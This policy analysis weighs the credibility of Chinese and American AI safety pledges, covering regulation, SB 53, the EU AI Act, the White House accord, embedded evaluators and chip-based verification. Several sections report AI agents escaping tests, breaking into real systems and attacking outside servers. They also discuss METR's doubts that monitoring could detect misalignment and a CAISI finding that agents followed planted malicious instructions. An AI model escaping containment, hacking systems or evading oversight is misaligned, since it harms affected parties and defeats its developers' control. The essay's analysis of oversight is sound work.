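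| Document | Who issued it | Legally binding? | What it covers on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) and their safety standard | Internet regulator, other agencies and standards bodies | Yes, through filing | A reminder in the 2024 version, with no required test |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Internet regulator and other agencies | Yes | Nothing |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 17 companies, through a ministry-guided alliance | No | Testing, with no red lines |
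| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 and 2025) | National cybersecurity standards committee | No | Loss of control and misuse |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No | Red lines and tests |

### How steady Chinese policy has been

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. It issued the final version that July together with six other government bodies, several of which are responsible for economic growth, science or industry. The final rules were much easier for companies to follow:

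| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempts models not offered to the Chinese public |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee its truth and accuracy | Companies must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem promptly, with no fixed deadline |
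| Users | Must prove their real identity | Requirement dropped |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No amount, with penalties left to existing laws |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold core socialist values |

The government broke no promise by changing the draft, which it had published for comment. Some of the changes were sensible, since no developer could have guaranteed that a chatbot would always tell the truth. But officials removed or loosened most of the requirements that would have slowed companies, while keeping the one that protected the party. This supports Singer and Sheehan's account of a policy that swings between control and growth, though political control of content has hardly changed.

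China's plans for a comprehensive AI law have also changed. The State Council, China's cabinet, has been working on one since mid-2023, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke noted in The Wire China. Its annual legislative plans included a draft AI law in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. In the meantime, legislators added a short passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the addition took effect in January 2026.

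In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. On 3 November the government's economic planning agency again promised faster legislation, along with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. By early December there was still no law. The party leadership controls the legislature and could pass the law quickly, so the delay probably reflects the leadership's own priorities or disagreements among ministries.

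The party made a related promise in July 2024, when its Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system. Elmgren and his co-authors write that many observers expected this to produce a body that would test frontier models within China. Seven months later the government instead backed CnAISDA, which they describe as more of a platform for international engagement than a supervision system.

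These delays suggest that Beijing will put off general safety promises when they conflict with growth. They don't show that it would abandon a specific limit it had announced, because in these cases it had set no deadline or precise content.

### The Chinese case against slowing down

When American executives called for an AI slowdown in September 2026, officials in Beijing did not discuss how one might work. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun named fear-mongering and "confrontation and vicious competition" as threats to global governance, and called for open and inclusive development. He did not say whether China would consider slowing down if others did.

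The rest of Amodei's essay helps explain the reaction. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay too, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

State media and Chinese academics then argued that the calls would mainly help American companies. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that governance should not be used to lock in existing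 technological advantages. Other experts Qi interviewed thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

This argument is partly right, because Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of the American lead, and no Chinese government could easily present that to its public as a fair exchange.

But an interested party can still be right about a danger, and Chen's own article listed recent safety problems at Anthropic and OpenAI. If officials in Beijing had expected American companies to slow down alone, they would have had reason to welcome the slowdown. Their hostility suggests that they doubted it would happen, or cared more about the accompanying chip restrictions.

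Some Chinese executives also think the danger is further off for them. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei said Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones reported and should build faster. Huawei makes AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown, but an Oxford researcher agreed that Chinese laboratories could not yet see these risks. If so, Chinese companies would start taking precautions only after reaching the level at which American models began to escape from tests.

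Chinese advisers repeated the case for development at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao would restrict only systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own goals.

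Gao's exception could become the trigger for a pause pledge, but someone would have to decide whether a model had met it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. A regulator that waited for proof would probably act too late.

According to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the speed of development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. His support for letting markets set the pace is striking from an adviser in a state-directed system. But aviation regulators can ground an aircraft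 until its maker shows that it is safe, so his comparison also supports giving regulators the power to stop a dangerous model.

Neither Gao nor Gong can commit the government. They advise it, and the Hong Kong forum produced no new rule.

### The warning in Qiushi

Two weeks before the forum, on 16 November, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, *Qiushi*, had published an essay with a much more alarming view of AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free from human constraints. 青原 wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative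 outlet.

The warning is one sentence in a long paragraph on risks that cross borders, and it comes after descriptions of deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay also blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that the resulting loss of trust has held back joint assessment of risks.

The proposed remedy, much milder than the warning, is for countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust through practical projects. In an extract published on 27 November, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) also calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross and for AI to remain under human control at all times. But the text does not explain where the red lines lie, who would enforce them or what would happen to a laboratory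 that crossed one.

jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change in policy. Still, the editors seem to have meant its warning about human survival seriously. They printed the sentence again in a second extract, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), and a party journal is unlikely to do that by accident.

Official media have even published the case for developing AI more slowly. In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, the party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of CnAISDA's leading members. Zeng said it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush and endanger humanity. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), carried the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

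The interview fits Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that Beijing is sceptical of a slowdown but has not rejected it. It does not show that officials would agree to one, because the party can publish a scientist's opinion without acting on it.

### No pause pledge to test

How much China would give up by pausing depends on whether its leaders want the most powerful AI as soon as possible. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that its leaders were not in a hurry to build it. They said most influential policy advisers doubted that AI able to match people at most mental work was close, and the government cared more about spreading existing AI through the economy. If they are right, Beijing would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, so the promise would be weak evidence of its commitment to safety.

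That evidence is now dated. In November 2026 jacquesthibs described Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese models have also moved closer to the frontier. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Hajdari, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Both developments mean that Beijing would give up more by pausing than it would have a year earlier.

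Chinese officials have long accepted that people should be able to stop AI. In a speech to the United Nations Security Council in July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, argued that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, includes the speech. But Zhang did not promise that China would press the button, and no Chinese official has since published conditions under which the country would stop or delay training.

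The Chinese record therefore contains no equivalent of Anthropic's 2023 promise, either kept or broken, but it does contain evidence that the government can enforce limits on AI companies. The regulator kept chatbots off the market for months in 2023, and the companies' models still follow the party's political limits when foreigners test them. As with bitcoin mining, the leadership wanted these limits and did not have to give up an advantage over the United States to impose them.

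Beijing could use its existing powers to produce better evidence that its safety commitments are credible. The regulator could add tests for hacking or biological weapons capabilities to the filing system, extend the system to unreleased models, and publish which test results would lead it to refuse approval. If it then blocked a leading model from Alibaba or DeepSeek while American rivals were releasing theirs, foreign governments would see China accept a competitive loss for AI safety for the first time.

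## Laws, government pressure and outside inspection

Beijing could make a safety promise compulsory by giving its regulator new instructions. Legislators in California and the European Union had to pass their own laws first, but regulators could then punish companies that broke them. Both laws now apply to frontier models.

### Making a company follow its own plan

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its strictest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework for limiting catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to a single incident that kills more than 50 people. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

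SB 53 therefore makes a company's own promises legally binding, which neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments did. Companies must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, the company still chooses what to promise, which weakens the law. It can change its framework whenever it likes if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company that withdrew a pause pledge as openly as Anthropic did in February would comply. Anthropic had also published a separate document for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can therefore put modest promises in the document the state enforces and ambitious ones in a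 voluntary document.

An early dispute arose over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. If the dispute went to court, a judge would have to interpret wording that OpenAI wrote and can change. No penalty under the law appears to have become public.

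The fine is also small, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company it can apply to. SB 53 raises the chance of detection (p) more than the penalty (F) in the earlier rule, p × F ≥ G.

### Europe's larger fines

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties itself instead of letting companies define them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

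A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of the law, and developers that follow it can more easily show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission's first cases may concern AI agents that escaped from tests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

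The companies may have a good defence, because the act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a planned trial, and nobody planned for the agents to reach real servers. If the exemption applies, European law has the same gap as China's measures on generative AI, which do not cover a dangerous model that a company has not yet offered to the public.

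The act also covers Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. The Commission could therefore punish Alibaba or DeepSeek for ignoring a serious risk even if Beijing chose not to. The threat of punishment would do less to deter a company that earned little in Europe, and Europe cannot inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou without China's cooperation.

### Who writes the American rules

Congress could replace SB 53 with a national law, which might be stronger or weaker. OpenAI published a proposal for one in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls its approach "reverse federalism" because the federal government would adopt rules from recent and pending state laws. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked that autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden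 so much state law.

A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of restraint until the regulation's terms are known. Amodei has since proposed requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limiting the speed of AI development. A law containing all of these would restrict Anthropic far more than SB 53 does. But a company risks little by supporting a bill that Congress is unlikely to pass.

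### The order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models above the 10²⁶ threshold to report the training and their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it.

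Revoking the order didn't break a promise in the usual sense, since Trump had campaigned on repealing it and a president may revoke a predecessor's orders. But any foreign government that had relied on the order as evidence of American caution would have been wrong within fifteen months. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* pointed out that developers had adopted the White House's voluntary commitments and worked with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. So some of the voluntary arrangements lasted longer than the compulsory one.

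### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also press a company to abandon limits it has set for itself. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its suppliers allow any lawful use.

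Pentagon officials maintained that they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose and that the law already restricted both. They also argued that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that existing law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data on millions of people.

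Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened to use emergency powers over industry or to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it contained similar limits.

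Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the label while it considered the case. Anthropic lost the contract but kept its limits, with partial protection from the courts. In June, The National (2026) still described the company as refusing to remove protections from its technology.

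The dispute is good evidence that an American company can keep a promise under direct pressure from its government. It is weaker evidence that a company would keep a promise to slow down, because the lost contract was small compared with Anthropic's other business. Basu noted that by late September the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A Chinese company that refused a similar demand from the People's Liberation Army could not expect a judge to take its side.

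The case also blurs the line between the two systems, since the American government was trying to direct a private laboratory. The government has used similar power to restrain AI. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim criticized the White House for deciding at its own discretion who could have dangerous AI capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models but kept the rulebook private. Because rivals cannot read the rules, they cannot tell whether officials are applying them.

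### What the signatories of the White House accord promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the other companies use.

Each company promised four layers of control, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the wording. The company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure the models did not hack other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also check them. An independent committee of the board would receive all the findings and make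 sure the company fixed any problems.

The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve a weak safeguard that worked as designed. The accord sets no minimum standard, deadline or penalty, and does not require a company to publish the auditor's findings.

The companies gave up little by signing the accord. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they had already adopted several of its practices, including safeguards that had failed to contain the model that attacked Hugging Face. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

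The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Until Congress acts, the closest thing to enforcement is California's SB 53, which would require a company to keep any of the accord's promises that it copied into its framework under that law.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
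| Who decides what is safe enough | The company | Legislators and the Commission | The company |
| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general | European Commission | Nobody |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Unreleased models | Companies send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Disputed | Companies promise to monitor them |

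### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outside auditor can learn only as much as a company lets it see. In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would study the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

Such access would let an outside evaluator check things that nobody could check before, such as whether a paused training run had really stopped or whether managers had moved the computing power to another project with the same purpose. A laboratory would also find it harder to hide a new AI model for months, the problem that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

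An evaluator's independence depends partly on who funds it. METR, the non-profit that Amodei gave as an example, has relied on donations and has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This avoids the conflict of interest that auditors face when they rely on fees from the companies they audit. But METR still depends on AI companies for information and access to their models, and it could not do this work without that access.

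Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot remove, but the company can remove the evaluators. He now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Such a law would give them similar protection if it also stopped a company from choosing or dismissing them at will.

Legal protection would not guarantee that inspectors are vigilant. Federal examiners worked inside the American bank Wells Fargo for years while its staff opened accounts that customers had not requested. In 2017, a review by their own agency found that the examiners had known in 2010 of some 700 internal complaints about sales practices and had not followed them up properly. Inspectors also need enough staff and authority to act on what they find.

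Inspection can improve a company's conduct before the inspector finds anything. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. While gathering records for METR in August, its staff noticed a batch that their earlier search had missed, which led them to a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. If it had not been preparing records for an outsider, Anthropic might have continued to believe that its first count was complete.

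### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed two parts of the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training.

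They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had read an internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression, and every audit based on public documents has this serious weakness.

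METR had much more access for its review of automated research two weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
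| Subject | Models pursuing harmful goals | AI automating AI research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or remove any part | Could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's view of catastrophic risk | Probably low, mainly because of limited abilities | Low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed |

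Anthropic did not use its veto in October. It suggested changes, and METR made small ones without altering its conclusions. Anthropic accepted some embarrassment by publishing such criticism six days before filing to sell shares. The veto still mattered, because readers cannot know how many critical reviews a company with a veto has blocked. The November terms are better because readers can now infer something when no redaction is mentioned.

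METR's disagreement about the threshold has no automatic consequence. Anthropic decides whether its own threshold has been crossed, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how it had revised its threshold for automated research since the previous report. METR can tell the public that Anthropic may be wrong but cannot order it to stop.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside these companies could escape their developers' control. No Chinese company took part.

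### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much from employees, who may fear for their jobs if they speak frankly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

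The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorized. A laboratory needs rules about sensitive information, since a careless disclosure could help someone steal a model. But justified or not, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators. If staff must clear each conversation with a manager, evaluators see roughly what the company wants them to see.

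American law only partly protects safety staff who report dangers at AI companies. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing them for reporting serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR or to journalists.

### Access to Chinese laboratories

No organization independent of the state is known to have employee-like access to a leading Chinese laboratory. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, although it has the expertise to test models for dangerous abilities. Its partner Concordia AI is private, but it cannot demand access to unreleased models or publish accusations that officials want to suppress.

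Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. These reports help the government control companies, but they don't help outsiders check the government. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law also extended restrictions to "work secrets", a vague category of official information that is not formally secret. An official who told a foreign evaluator about a dangerous test would risk much more than losing their job.

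However, outsiders can often learn more about released Chinese models than about American ones. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it for as long as they like, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way and reported in September 2025 that AI agents running on the most secure one were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, but researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests.

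Testing a published model reveals little about how the company made it. An outsider cannot learn from the weights whether an earlier version escaped during training, whether managers ignored a warning, or whether the military is already using a stronger model. Most of the promises that matter for a slowdown are about facts like these.

### Why an open system can look worse

Much of the evidence against American companies comes from people who were free to speak publicly. On the day of the accord, as Basu recounted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded safety warnings from their own staff. Months later the company's models attacked outside systems. The public knows of Anthropic's break-ins because Anthropic announced them. Dismissed researchers gave their own version of events, and METR published its doubts. A comparable failure in a Chinese laboratory might be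 reported to a regulator but never made public.

Suppose that laboratories in an open country break 20 promises in a year and those in a closed country break 60. If outsiders learn of 60 per cent of the breaches in the open country and 10 per cent in the closed one, they will count 12 in the open country and six in the closed one. They might conclude that the closed country's laboratories were twice as reliable, although they broke three times as many promises.

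These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates, so an observer cannot correct the count of known breaches. The lack of known scandals in China is not evidence of hidden ones either. Because Chinese officials can demand answers from a company without a court order, they may well stop some breaches that American officials would never hear of. The number of known breaches is therefore very weak evidence of which system breaks more promises.

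Some comparisons do not depend on how much outsiders can see inside each country. The Seoul commitments required companies to publish a safety framework by a set date, so a failure to publish was equally visible for Chinese and American companies. The American signatories did much better than the Chinese ones. Tests of published models are also fair if the testers use the same method for each. Safety incidents and broken internal rules are the worst basis for comparison, though they attract the most news coverage.

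China's internet regulator publicizes some wrongdoing by announcing campaigns against companies that break its rules, as it did with AI products in 2025. These announcements make companies look bad and the regulator look effective. They would not include a breach that officials had approved.

Disclosure bias can also lead executives to admit less if investors and journalists punish their company for admitting an incident but never find out about a rival's. SB 53 reduces this risk by making reports compulsory and exempting them from the state's public records law, with anonymised summaries due from 2027. This confidentiality encourages honest reporting, but Californians will not know which company had the incident.

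### A channel for reporting incidents

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could inform each government about AI accidents in the other country. Amodei welcomed it as a reporting hotline. The channel would be useful if an escaped AI agent attacked foreign computers, since the victim's government might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

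The channel works only if somebody answers and tells the truth. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking also provided for a hotline, and three years later American officials accused China of breaking it. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation.

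Governments also have to know about an incident before they can report it. Chinese officials can order a laboratory to tell them. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to a state office, which may pass the reports on to the federal government, but companies otherwise largely decide for themselves what to tell Washington. The government in the market-driven system might therefore report fewer incidents through the channel, even if its leaders meant to keep their word.

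One government's report to another would be most convincing if it were embarrassing and the other government could not have discovered the problem alone. If China told the United States that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and explained how, American officials would learn about both the accident and China's willingness to disclose embarrassing information. They would learn almost nothing from a year without reports.

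### What counting chips can confirm

Neither government would let the other's inspectors read a laboratory's internal messages, so proposals for verifying a slowdown usually begin with computing power. Training a frontier model takes many chips, which are easier to track than research ideas. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a useful example because SB 53 uses that threshold.

The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a large training run. With 100,000 of them, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days and draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. With 10,000, it would take about 289 days and draw around 14 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. Newer chips need less time and power. Satellite images and electricity records could therefore reveal a fast training run more easily than a slow, secret one.

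Inspectors can find a data centre without learning what its chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips. The developer would then have to rerun small parts of its declared training to show that the fingerprints matched.

If a fraction f of the chips took part in a secret run, and each one kept a record of it, the chance that a sample of n chips would include at least one of them is:

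1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a hidden run used 5 per cent of a data centre's chips, inspectors who checked a sample of 60 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. They would not need to look at every chip or see the company's code. But this works only for chips they know about. Smuggled chips and undeclared chips from a domestic factory would not be in the sample, and China now makes its own AI chips.

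Both governments would also have to trust the recording device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied building any. An American device that reported on Chinese data centres would confirm those suspicions, so engineers from both countries would have to design or examine the device together. Nobody has yet used such a system to enforce an agreement between rivals.

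Even perfect monitoring of chips would measure only one part of AI progress. Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power every year, and a company can also use less by training on the outputs of a stronger model. Inspectors could confirm that no declared data centre had exceeded a limit on training runs without being able to confirm that AI had stopped becoming more capable, or that a laboratory was using the extra time to make it safe.
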